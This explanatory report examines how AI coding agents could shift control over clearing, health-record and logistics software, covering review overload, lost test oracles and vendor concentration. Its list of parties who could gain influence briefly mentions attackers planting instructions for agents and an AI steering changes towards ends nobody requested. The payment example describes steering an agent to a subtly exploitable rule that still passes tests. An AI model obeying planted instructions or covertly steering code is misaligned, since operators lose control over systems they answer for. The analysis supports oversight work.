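# How AI coding agents could shift influence over the software that runs financial, health and logistics systems

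## How a change reaches critical software, and who decides it

Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write and edit code and run commands, with people checking some or none of the steps. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Companies have begun to use them on critical software, such as the programs that settle share and bond trades, hold patients' records or track goods in transit.

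Every critical software system has an operator, the institution that runs it and answers for it when it fails. Operators include hospitals, ports and clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and seller of a security and make sure the trade is completed. Operators have rarely written all of their own software. They buy packages from vendors and build on free code written by strangers. But they have kept, at least formally, the final decision on what goes live. That decision is spread over many small approvals, and agents can now do part of the work behind each one, so an operator could lose much of its control without ever deciding to give it up.

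### From request to production

A system's codebase is all of its source code, configuration and tests. Production is the live system that real users and transactions depend on. A change begins as an edit to the codebase and affects the outside world only when it reaches production. Most institutions use roughly the same route to get it there.

A change starts with a request, perhaps because a rule has changed, a customer has complained, or a researcher has found a security flaw that needs a patch, meaning a fix to existing software. The request settles what the system should do, and how much it leaves open matters a great deal later on. Programmers have traditionally worked from formal written specifications. Bulda and Degtiarenko (2026), in *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding*, expect that requests in ordinary language may gradually replace these because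 they save time. Both work for Exactpro, a company that sells software testing, so they stand to gain if people worry about this shift. The shift is still plausible, because an agent can produce a working change from one sentence, without a detailed specification.

Whoever then writes the code chooses the method and settles many details the request didn't mention, such as how to round a number, what to do when a field is empty, and which dependency to bring in. A dependency is outside code that a program needs in order to work, and it is often open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) describe how an agent starts from a plain-language description, breaks the job into subtasks, writes the code, writes and runs tests, fixes what fails and prepares the result for review. According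 to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at that company still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

Programmers usually write tests alongside the code. A test is a small program that feeds the software an input and compares the output with the expected one, so whoever writes the expected output, whether a person or an agent, decides what counts as correct. Testers need an independent statement of how the system should behave, called a test oracle. Bulda and Degtiarenko point out that they lose it when the formal specification disappears. If one agent derives both the code and the tests from the same sentence, it can misread the sentence the same way in both, and the tests will pass.

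The author then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that waits for review before anyone merges it. Review is an effective check only if the reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to reject the change. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied 9,428 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular open-source Python projects up to November 2025. The projects merged 7,293 of them, about 77%, but the rate ranged from 90% for Codex to 38% for Devin, an agent from the company Cognition. The researchers also compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or somewhat less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. However, most of this was repetitive, well-structured work on public projects, and a merge does not show how closely anyone read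 the change.

Agents can review code as well as write it. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer running on Claude, the company's own model, reads proposed changes before they can be merged. When the company ran it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This extra check is useful, but it makes one supplier's model both author and reviewer at a time when people already struggle to read everything that agents submit.

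After a change is merged, it goes through the deployment pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release code. People decide in advance which tests must pass, who must sign off, and whether the new version goes to all users at once or to a few first. These rules are often stored in configuration files inside the codebase, so an agent that can propose a change to the payment code may also be able to propose a change to the rules. Some agents also have permission to start a release themselves.

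Finally, the operator's staff watch the system run. They decide whether it is behaving normally and, if it isn't, whether to repair the change or order a rollback, which returns the live system to its earlier version. Agents can help with the diagnosis. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of its model-training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude isolated the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. This is a company's anecdote about its own product, and failures in a training cluster do less harm than failures in a payment system, but it shows that agents can work on this last step as well as the earlier ones.

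### How much of the code agents write

The newest figures for the share of code written by AI come from companies that sell coding agents, and they measure different things. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said that engineers approve it. By October he no longer favored that measure. In an interview covered in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he pointed instead to the first four weeks after the launch of Argon, which the newspaper describes as a coding agent that Google uses internally. Code submissions rose by 30% and rollbacks fell by about a third. If that lasts, it is evidence against the fear that more agent-written code must mean more breakage. However, four weeks is a short period, the count is Google's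 own, and the figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from Argon.

Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The company traced lines merged to production back to Claude, and it considers the figure conservative, partly because the tracing has gaps. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites a higher figure for September from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, which says Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" to the codebase. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted that the filing does not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and that Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. When Anthropic published the 80% figure,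 it mentioned that its leaders were already saying 90% or more if scripts and experimental code were included. Some of the apparent rise may therefore come from a change in what was counted.

Measurements from outside these companies are lower. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with smaller shares elsewhere. The study came out in January 2026, so the code it examined was written before then.

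The closest figures for critical software come from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026). In its survey, 42% of financial firms had AI in full deployment for software engineering and another 33% were piloting or developing it, which made this the industry's most mature use of AI. The firms took part voluntarily and reported on themselves between October 2025 and January 2026, and a relatively high share of them were smaller institutions. A bigger limitation is that the percentages are shares of firms, not of code, so a bank where every programmer uses an agent may count the same as a bank where one team does. None of these numbers cover hospitals or ports.

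### What counts as influence

Even a reliable figure for the share of code that agents write would not measure how much control they have over the software. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but nobody concludes that they control banks' software, because a compiler is supposed to preserve the programmer's decisions. Agents make decisions that the request left open, so a measure of their control should count those decisions.

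Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is far below the 90% figure for code. The two percentages are shares of different totals, but the gap suggests that the share of code is a poor measure of who is in charge.

Influence over software means the power to settle what a system does. Three tests measure it:

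- Who could have made the change come out differently?
- Would anyone have noticed?
- How costly is it to undo?

Whether a reviewer could have rejected a change depends on time as well as authority. A reviewer with forty pull requests waiting and two minutes for each may reject any of them, but in practice rejects only those that look wrong at a glance. The operator of the software also has to see a change before it can contest it. Rolling back a change may restore the old code in minutes, but it does not reverse payments already made or bring back lorries already sent. Changes also become harder to undo the longer they stay in place, because more software comes to rely on them.

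The answers don't combine into a single score. Someone who can rewrite half a system may have less influence than someone who can change one line, if the rewrite is visible to colleagues who can reverse it within hours and nobody will look at the line for a year.

### Who could gain it

When people lose control over a decision they used to make, any of several parties could take it over, and more than one may do so at once.

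- The operator's own managers. A manager who can get a change straight from an agent no longer has to persuade a programmer, who might have objected. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, on a study of Anthropic's workforce, reports that the number of commits (saved edits to a codebase) by managers has doubled and that other non-engineers increasingly write and deploy code. Here the influence stays inside the institution that answers for the system, which makes this the mildest case, but a check has gone.
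- A software vendor, the company that sells and maintains the package an operator runs. With agents it can ship more changes than its customers can examine. It could also lose influence, if agents make it cheap for an operator to write a replacement.
- An AI supplier, the company that trains or provides the model behind an agent. Its training shapes which option the model tends to produce when a request leaves several open, and a new version can shift that tendency for many customers together. The same position can give rise to common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a faulty component or supplier.
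- An attacker, who might plant instructions where an agent will pick them up, tamper with a dependency, or use an agent to find flaws first.
- The AI system itself, if training has left it with tendencies that steer changes towards ends no person asked for.
- Nobody, when changes pile up that no one chose.

Survey answers already point towards the last of these. Bulda and Degtiarenko cite a survey of 200 technology leaders by CloudBees, a software vendor, which coined the phrase "problem without ownership". Asked who would be accountable if a change broke production, the organisations gave answers ranging from the developer who committed the code to the chief technology officer. Opinion in finance is also divided over who is responsible for AI in general. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated institution, while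 only 18% of the industry did. Firms most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

Business Today reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so people there still control many of the next steps. How much influence this gives them depends on how carefully they review each step, since they can approve one in a second by typing "yes".

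### One change, two authors

Suppose a payment system closes at 16:00, and its operator wants it to reject payment messages that come in late. The request doesn't specify which time counts: when the sender stamped the message, when it reached the operator, or when the program processed it. On a quiet day these times differ by about a second or less, but on a busy day messages queue, and one that arrived at 15:58 may not be processed until 16:03.

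Suppose an employee on the payments team writes the rule. She has seen those queues, so she asks the operations staff which time should count, and they agree on time of arrival. She adds a test with a message that arrives at 15:58 and reaches processing at 16:03. Her reviewer, who will be on call if anything breaks, asks what the sender will be told, so the employee adds a notice. After the release, staff watch the number of rejections for a few days.

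Several people, all working for the operator, could have changed how this rule was written, and they knew there was a choice to make. A mistake had a fair chance of being found before release or soon after. The code could be rolled back in a few minutes, but its effects would be hard to undo whoever wrote it, because a wrongly rejected payment would have missed the day's settlement and the bank expecting the money might have had to borrow overnight.

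Now suppose a manager types the same request into a coding agent. The shortest code that does the job compares the current time with 16:00, so the deadline applies to when a payment is processed, not when it arrives. The agent writes that code and two tests that each send a single message, one at 15:59 and one at 16:01. Both tests pass. An automated reviewer reports no defect, and a human reviewer sees twelve tidy lines and approves them. The system runs without trouble for weeks. Then, on a busy day at the end of a quarter, it rejects several hundred payments that arrived on time but were processed after 16:00.

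The manager could have prevented this by writing one more sentence, and the reviewer by asking one question. The AI supplier could have too, though more remotely, since its training shaped how the model interpreted the request, and another operator that gives the same model the same request may now have the same fault. But none of the three chose time of processing, which makes this a small example of the "nobody" case. The operator learned of the fault late, from angry banks, and by then other teams may have built their reports on the new rule.

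Someone could also exploit the same gap deliberately. A version that went by the sender's own time stamp would let a bank backdate a message and get it in after closing. It would be just as short and would pass the same two tests. It would also be harder to notice, because it rejects no honest payments and so gives nobody a reason to complain. An attacker who could steer the agent towards that version would do well on all three tests by changing a few words.

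All of this could happen even if the agent were as good a programmer as the employee. A hurried employee could have written the same twelve lines, and a more careful agent might have searched the codebase, found the queue and asked which time to use. It also matters little who writes the code. If the manager had specified time of arrival in the request, and someone in operations had written the 15:58 test, the operator would still have decided the change even if the agent had written every line of it.

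## What clearing, health-record and supply-chain systems depend on

The operator in the payment example could fix the rule on its own once the banks had complained, but many operators could not. The company that handles most US clearing maintains its own core programs. Hospitals buy theirs from a few vendors, and freight companies use a mix of rented software and old in-house tools. The same edit by a coding agent can therefore be a nuisance in one system and do permanent harm in another, and different people can stop it in each.

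### How a clearing house turns trades into payments

In the United States, the buyer and seller in a share trade normally exchange money and shares one business day after agreeing to the trade. If the seller goes bankrupt before then, the buyer may have to buy the shares elsewhere at a higher price. A clearing house takes over this risk by becoming the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. So that it can complete trades when a member fails, it requires each member to deposit collateral, called margin, against the risk of its open trades.

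Because every member now deals with the same counterparty, the clearing house can subtract what each one owes from what it is due. This is called netting. Suppose A owes B $100 million, B owes C $90 million and C owes A $80 million. Paid separately, those debts would require $270 million in transfers. After netting, A pays $20 million, and B and C receive $10 million each.

Now suppose a person or a coding agent rewrites the filter that removes cancelled trades before the calculation, and the new version also removes C's debt to A.

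| Member | Owes | Is due | Correct result | Result without C's debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | pays 20 | pays 100 |
| B | 90 | 100 | receives 10 | receives 10 |
| C | 80 | 90 | receives 10 | receives 90 |

A planned to pay 20 million but must find 100 million the same day. The filter dropped about 30% of the gross debt and increased A's payment fivefold. Netting greatly reduces payments because most debts cancel out, so even a modest omission can be very large compared with the net amount left to pay.

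The faulty result still balances. The clearing house takes in 100 and pays out 100, so a test that only compares the two totals will pass. To catch the fault, a test has to start from the original trades and work out each member's position separately, and preferably someone other than the filter's author would write it.

A would probably notice quickly, because it has its own record of what C owes it. If it complains before the money moves, the clearing house can correct the filter and rerun the calculation. If it complains later, the clearing house has to get back 80 million that C shouldn't have, and A may already have borrowed at short notice or sold assets cheaply. If A could not raise the money, the clearing house might start treating it as in default even though it is healthy.

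The code also determines which trades to accept, who receives shares first when too few arrive, and how much margin each member must deposit. Errors in margin can be harder to spot than errors in netting. If a formula sets margin slightly too low, members have little reason to complain about depositing less, and the shortfall matters only when a large member fails.

### DTCC, its cloud move and its agents

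In the United States, three subsidiaries of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which the financial industry owns, do most of the clearing and safekeeping of securities. The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) clears nearly all trades between brokers in shares, corporate bonds and municipal bonds. The Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) clears government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) is the central depository where firms hold their securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is their main regulator. According to its *Notice of No Objection to Advance Notices* (2025), they were then the only companies offering these services in the US equity and government-securities markets.

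DTCC (2026) values the transactions its subsidiaries processed in 2024 at $3.7 quadrillion, a figure that counts the same money many times as it changes hands. DTCC executives reported that FICC's daily volume in government securities grew from about $9.1 trillion at the end of 2024 to more than $13.2 trillion on December 1, 2025. If NSCC's netting program went wrong, brokers would have no other clearing house for their share trades that afternoon.

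They would also have little quiet time to wait for a fix. NSCC now clears trades 24 hours a day on business days, with a one-hour pause on weeknights for some supporting systems, according to Protos' *World’s biggest clearinghouse didn’t need to XRP to go round the clock*. Before that change, staff could install a new version overnight and still have hours to undo it, but that window is now much shorter.

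At the same time, DTCC is moving some of its most important programs to another company's computers. Clearing houses have to notify the SEC before making changes that could affect their risks, and in August 2024 the three subsidiaries gave notice that they wanted to run a set of core clearing, settlement and risk applications on a public cloud. The SEC asked for more information and invited public comments on the plan, but received no comments. In June 2025 it announced that it did not object. In April 2026, DTCC named the provider as Amazon Web Services (AWS).

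Under the plan, the applications will run in two regions, each with three separate groups of data centers. One region will process transactions while the other stands by with a copy of the data. DTCC will keep some data centers of its own so it can eventually leave the cloud if it needs to, but they could not take over during a short outage. The SEC judged a complete outage less likely than under the existing arrangement, which relies on one main data center and one backup. That judgment seems reasonable for fires, power cuts and broken machines. But all six groups belong to one provider, so a fault in something they share could make several fail at once.

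The SEC also considered what would happen if the cloud provider wanted to end the relationship. The contract requires the provider to give long notice, and the clearing agencies keep the encryption keys, so the provider cannot read their data. Under these terms, a cloud host could stop the netting program from running, but it has no obvious way to change what A owes. A coding agent could change that amount by editing the code that calculates it.

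In January, DTCC's chief information officer, Lynn Bishop, said in the company's *Navigating Transformation* (2026) that it had started to use "AI agents and coding tools" and was already seeing productivity gains while keeping oversight. The April announcement added that DTCC uses Amazon's AI tools to speed up software development and testing and is piloting Amazon's agents across the development process. The mention of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, came from an Amazon executive. DTCC's digital assets division uses GitHub Copilot.

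None of this shows that an agent has written netting code. DTCC has much other software, and it announced the tools and the core migration together without claiming that the tools are doing the migration. The trade publication A-Team Insight noted in *DTCC Takes Core Clearing Infrastructure to Public Cloud in Landmark Migration* that DTCC had not disclosed when each application would move or in what order. In DTCC's *Modernizing Market Infrastructure* (2026), Bishop promised a phased move over several years and said the cloud would add to existing controls, not replace them.

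However, the core programs are changing. DTCC is moving off the mainframes, or large central computers, that have long run its clearing systems. It is also building a new version of Continuous Net Settlement (CNS), the NSCC system that does the netting. According to *The Path Forward* (2025), DTCC planned to launch the new version in the last quarter of 2026 and new settlement connections a year later. Coding agents would be an obvious choice for a rewrite this large, but they would have many chances to change a rule by accident.

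The existing CNS is a useful safeguard, and members can keep testing against it until the new one goes live. If DTCC feeds both versions the same trades, any difference in the results points to either a deliberate change or a mistake. Testers can use the old system's results as the expected answers, which are otherwise hard to find. Once DTCC switches the old system off, later changes to the new one will need some other independent check.

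The members' own records are another check, but agents are starting to work on those too. Banks and brokers use reconciliation software to compare their list of trades with everyone else's. Duco, a British vendor of such software, has released agents that help build these comparisons, and The Paypers' *Duco launches agentic operations platform for finance* reports its claim that ten financial firms use them in production. By Duco's account, setting up a new comparison now takes four hours instead of two days, with about 20 minutes of agent work and the rest human review. It is reassuring that the agents use existing matching and audit functions instead of replacing them. Even so, if A's comparison left out the same kind of trade as the clearing house's filter, A might not know why its bill was so high.

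### What a health record decides

A hospital's electronic health record system stores patient information and passes instructions between the people treating them. Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient who reported a penicillin allergy eight years ago. The system has to find the allergy, recognize that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, and warn the doctor. If the doctor picks another drug, the system sends the order to the pharmacy, shows the nurse when to give it, and later creates a charge for the dose. It also logs who opens the patient's record.

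Faults at these points have different effects. If orders don't reach the pharmacy, nurses notice within the hour and start phoning. If billing codes are wrong, insurers refuse claims and the hospital runs short of money weeks later, though the patient may be fine. If the access log misses some entries, treatment continues as usual, but the hospital can no longer tell whether an employee has been reading a neighbor's file.

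The allergy check is the most dangerous of these because a doctor who gets no warning can't tell whether the program found no allergy or didn't run the check. Doctors and pharmacists can still catch the mistake from memory or by asking the patient, but they may do so less often if the program has been reliable for years.

Epic, the largest US vendor of health-record systems, stores each fact once and uses it everywhere. Seth Howard, its executive vice president for research and development, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's Seth Howard on leadership changes* that each patient has one date of birth, one set of allergies and one medication list. This prevents the common and serious problem of the emergency department knowing about an allergy when the ward does not. But a program that damages the one list damages it for everybody. Another Epic executive, Seth Hain, has said that there can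 be more than a hundred handoffs between people as a record follows a patient from the emergency department to care at home. If an entry were wrong, each of those people would start from the same error.

### Epic's market share and its use of Claude Code

In 2025, three companies supplied the health-record software for about four in five US acute care hospitals, which treat urgent and short-term illness. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems* gives figures from KLAS Research, which surveys health software. Epic had 43.7% of these hospitals, Oracle Health 21.9% and Meditech 14.7%. Epic's share of beds was higher, at 56.9%, because the hospitals that use it are larger than average.

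Hospitals can switch health-record vendors, and Oracle Health lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025. But they have few vendors to choose from. In *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases*, KLAS Research confirmed new purchases from only five vendors that year. Switching also takes years and costs a great deal. Of the Oracle Health customers that KLAS sampled, 35% said either that they might leave or that they wanted to but couldn't. When a hospital that can't leave objects to a change, it can't credibly threaten to switch vendors.

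Health systems that use Epic generally run their own copies of the program and adapt them with local order lists, warnings and permissions. A fault in Epic's code therefore spreads as customers install the version that contains it, and the first to find it can alert the rest. Faults in local settings usually stay within one health system.

Health systems are getting larger, though, and some are consolidating their record systems. UPMC in Pittsburgh is moving its hospitals to a single copy of Epic, and Northwell Health in New York is replacing more than 30 record systems across 28 hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *9 Epic updates in 30 days*. Removing old programs that did not work well together may well make patients safer overall, but it also means that one wrong setting can affect more of them.

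The best account of Epic's use of coding agents is *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, a page for prospective customers published by Anthropic, which sells the agent Epic uses, Claude Code. Hain says more than half of Epic's use of Claude Code comes from people who are not software developers. His example is a pharmacist at Epic who built a working prototype of new features for MyChart, the app in which patients read test results and write to their doctors. Colleagues could try the prototype instead of reading a description of it.

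A prototype is not production software, and neither Hain nor Anthropic says how much of Epic's released code Claude writes, so the share could be large or close to zero. Even so, the pharmacist may have had more say over MyChart than before, because he could show what he wanted without first persuading a developer to build it. That is probably good, since he knows how patients take their medicines, as long as developers still examine what goes into the real product.

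Hain also says that Epic uses new AI capabilities to run extra checks on code before release, and Diaz reported in *Epic's cybersecurity push* (2026) that Epic uses AI to look for security flaws. An agent that only checks code has less influence than one that writes it, because a false alarm takes up some of a developer's time, while an unwanted edit may affect a patient. The checking agent gains influence if developers start to treat a clean result as permission to release.

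Agents may also reach hospitals through software configuration. At its 2026 users' meeting, Epic presented an "analyst build assistant", an agent that helps hospital staff configure their own copy of the software. Configuration often includes deciding which drugs appear first in a list and which warnings interrupt a doctor. Hospital staff would still be responsible for these choices. But if thousands of analysts accept the same agent's first suggestion, many hospitals could end up with the same settings without anyone at Epic or the hospitals having decided that they should.

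These uses are separate from the AI features that Epic sells to clinicians. According to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, more than 85% of Epic's customers use some of its AI, for tasks such as drafting notes, preparing orders and helping with billing. Those tools affect patients' day-to-day care, but their popularity is not evidence that agents write the record system's code.

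### Warehouses, transport, ports and customs

A shipment of frozen fish may depend on four kinds of software before it reaches a shop. A transport system chooses the carrier, combines loads and plans the route. At the port, another program decides where each container goes in the stack, which crane moves it and which lorry may enter the gate. Customs software calculates the duty and determines whether the goods need inspecting. A warehouse system then tells workers where to put the boxes and which to pick first.

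A container of fish can get stuck at a port even when each program works correctly. If customs releases the container but the message never reaches the port, the port will turn the driver away at the gate. Lorries then queue outside, containers fill the space that the next ship needs, and refrigerated goods have to stay plugged in. Staff can move some cargo with telephones and paper, but a large terminal handles far too many containers for them to keep up.

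Market share is harder to measure in logistics than in hospitals, because a large company may use different software in each country and for each kind of work. One widely used vendor is WiseTech Global, an Australian company whose software tracks containers and handles customs. In *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026), the company claims to serve 23 of the 25 largest freight forwarders, the firms that arrange shipments for others. Some of the 23 may use its software for only part of their business, since WiseTech counts only 11 of them among the companies that have signed up for a large rollout of CargoWise, its main product.

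The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows how much a long software outage can cost a logistics company, although it did not involve a coding agent. Attackers hid destructive software in an update to an accounting program widely used in Ukraine. The software reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, which used the program there, and spread through the company's global network. Port terminals could not process containers normally, and Maersk could not take bookings as usual. The company rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in roughly ten days. It put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, not including costs to customers whose goods were late.

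In November 2024, a ransomware attack on Blue Yonder, an American vendor of supply-chain software, disrupted systems that it hosted for customers. The British supermarket chain Morrisons had to use backup processes for its fresh-food warehouses, and Starbucks managers in the United States had to record employees' hours by hand. Neither company was the target, but both rented software from Blue Yonder and had to wait for the vendor to recover.

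An outage is obvious, but a wrong instruction can keep sending goods the wrong way while every screen looks normal. The loss then depends partly on how long people take to notice, and neither attack is a good guide to that kind of loss.

### Where coding agents work in logistics

The clearest case is at Odyssey Logistics, a US freight company that serves industrial customers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cognizant & Cognition save 37% at Odyssey Logistics*, describes how a seven-person team from the consultancy Cognizant used the coding agent Devin to rebuild parts of Odyssey's transport management platform. Devin converted old Microsoft Access and Visual Basic forms into cloud software. The new version is live and handles incoming orders and tracks shipments. Odyssey says the project cut the cost of migrating its old software by 37%.

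Devin also produced tests, deployment pipelines and documentation for the new code, so it took part in nearly every step from request to release. This gave it a lot of influence unless the seven people checked its work closely. Old forms of this kind often contain rules that nobody has written down, such as a special surcharge for one customer or a warning about a certain chemical. The best check is to run past shipments through both the old and new systems and compare the results.

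The customer reported the saving itself, and its suppliers have an interest in publicizing the project. The figure is also weak evidence of quality. Devin had the lowest merge rate of the five agents that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, although open-source maintainers reviewing pull requests are in a different position from a paid team directing the agent's work. The case still shows that agent-written code now handles real shipments at a named company.

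WiseTech's plans are much larger but less specific. In February 2026 it announced that it would cut teams by up to half, starting with product development and customer service, with about 2,000 jobs likely to go. Its chief executive, Zubin Appoo, said that "the era of manually writing code as the core act of engineering is over". According to Hindustan Times' *WiseTech Global to cut 30% workforce*, the cuts affect almost 30% of the company's staff, and Appoo's presentation showed swarms of AI agents working under human supervision.

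WiseTech did not name the coding tools it uses or say how much of CargoWise's code they write. Companies also have reasons to attribute job cuts to AI, since investors may prefer that explanation to weak sales or earlier overhiring. WiseTech had just taken on heavy debt to buy a competitor, e2open, and some of the cuts are at e2open.

WiseTech Global's software does seem to be changing faster. The company reported 1,060 product enhancements in the second half of 2025, compared with an average of about 630 per half-year over the five years to the end of 2025. It also spent 28% more on research and development than a year earlier, so AI may not be the main cause. But examining each change takes a freight forwarder about as much work whatever the cause. If the vendor then has half as many developers and support staff, the forwarder may also find it harder to reach someone who knows why a customs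 rule works as it does.

Comparable accounts from port operators and customs authorities are hard to find. This may mean they use coding agents less, but many of them buy software from vendors who don't publish how they write it. The evidence for logistics as a whole therefore comes largely from one contractor's project and one vendor's statements to investors.

### The same mistake in three places

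To compare the three systems, suppose a new filter in each one drops entries it should keep. At a clearing house, it drops C's debt. In a hospital, it drops allergies recorded without a description of the patient's reaction. At a port, it drops the temperature setting for refrigerated containers that arrive by rail.

| | Clearing | Health records | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast it spreads | To every affected member at the next netting run | Through one health system at once, and to others as they install the update | With the next containers, or to many customers at once if the vendor hosts the program |
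| Who may notice first | A, when it sees its bill | A pharmacist or the patient, possibly after a dose | Whoever opens a warm container, perhaps days later |
| What staff can restore | The balances, if C returns the money | The allergy list, from a backup | The setting for later containers |
| What they cannot undo | A's emergency borrowing, or a default that followed | An injury or death | Spoiled goods and missed deliveries |

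Clearing errors spread fastest, but people are also quick to object to them. Both sides of a trade keep records, and one of them usually loses money when the clearing house makes a mistake. The sender, carrier and buyer of a shipment also have copies of its details, although they may not compare them until the goods arrive. For an allergy record, the only other reliable source may be the patient, who may be unconscious when the information is needed.

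Although health records are the easiest of the three systems to restore, the harm from a failure is the hardest to repair. A technician might recover a whole allergy list in minutes, but this would not help a patient who had already received the wrong drug. Undoing payments in a clearing system could take days of argument between firms and their lawyers, but most of the loss is money, so the parties can compensate one another.

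The systems also differ in who can order a correction. DTCC can change its own netting code, and the firms that own it have the expertise and the incentive to insist that it does. A hospital can warn its pharmacists and switch off a faulty feature, but if the mistake is in the vendor's code, the hospital has to wait for a patch. The fish importer may have no contract with the company that wrote the port's software and may not know the company's name.

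## When AI writes code faster than people can review it

A reviewer who spots a faulty netting filter before release can stop it with one comment. After release, the same fault may force a clearing house's members to raise tens of millions of dollars in an afternoon. Coding agents make review less reliable because they increase the number of changes much faster than institutions increase reviewers' time. Even if an institution still requires a person to approve every change, each approval can become weaker evidence that the code is sound.

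### Fifty hours of review

A hypothetical software team has 50 hours a week to review 100 pull requests, which allows 30 minutes for each. If agents raise the number of pull requests to 2.09 times its old level, the increase per developer that one company recorded, the team has to review 209 in the same 50 hours. That leaves about 14 minutes for each.

The team could keep spending half an hour on each change, but its reviewers would then finish 100 a week while another 109 joined the queue. After four weeks, 436 changes would be waiting, and a new one would wait about a month. The team could also review 100 changes properly each week and merge the other 109 unread. Reviewing all 209 properly would take about 105 hours a week.

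It might find some of those hours, since programmers who no longer type the code have more time to read it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 34% of surveyed developers said they had set aside more time for review, and 36% said they judged how risky or important a change was before deciding how closely to read it. That is sensible, because a spelling correction doesn't need 14 minutes of review. But a reviewer can misjudge the risk, and the twelve tidy lines that applied the 16:00 payment deadline to the wrong moment would have looked harmless.

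Better code from agents may not reduce the number of bugs reviewers have to find, because agents also increase the number of changes. Suppose one change in 20 contains a bug, whoever writes it. A team that goes from about 100 changes a week to 200 then receives about ten bugs a week instead of five, with the same hours to find them. An equal bug rate is a reasonable assumption for public Python projects, where Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found little difference between agents and people. Agents also shift work from the person submitting code to the person reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that code now takes less effort to produce while reviewers' attention is still scarce, so someone can create half an hour's work for a colleague in about a minute.

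### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

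| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The company's total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The changes were also longer. If the invented team's pull requests had grown in the same way, its reviewers' time per line would have fallen from about 51 seconds to about 14.

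All three of the team's unattractive options occurred at this company. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Changes that did get a written human review waited longer. The slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours from first commit to merge, and that threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak before falling to about 73. By the end, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review. The company sped up again mostly by letting changes bypass human reviewers, with some going through AI review and automatic approval instead.

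AI probably didn't cause the whole increase in output. The researchers' main estimate is that it multiplied output by 1.46, but the tools weren't assigned at random, and some of their other methods give lower estimates. The cause makes little difference to a reviewer with a full queue. A more important caveat is that the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending on it. The effect was also much weaker in old code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Hospitals' and clearing houses' old core programs may therefore see a smaller increase in code, at least until someone rewrites them, as DTCC is now doing with its netting system.

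Other companies report a similar pattern, though AI suppliers and software vendors wrote most of the reports. Anthropic says its merges per day have grown more than tenfold, and its *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) lists review among the things that "broke". *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work. In those figures, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review took 91% longer.

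### What a flat revert rate can miss

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that cancel earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after the surge than before it. This is evidence that reviewers had not begun to let through large numbers of obviously broken changes, since their colleagues should then have cancelled more of them. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They therefore seem to have been busier in general, not especially busy with repairs.

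However, if the revert rate stays flat while the number of changes doubles, the number of reverts also doubles. At this company, reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, a smaller increase than for pull requests overall.

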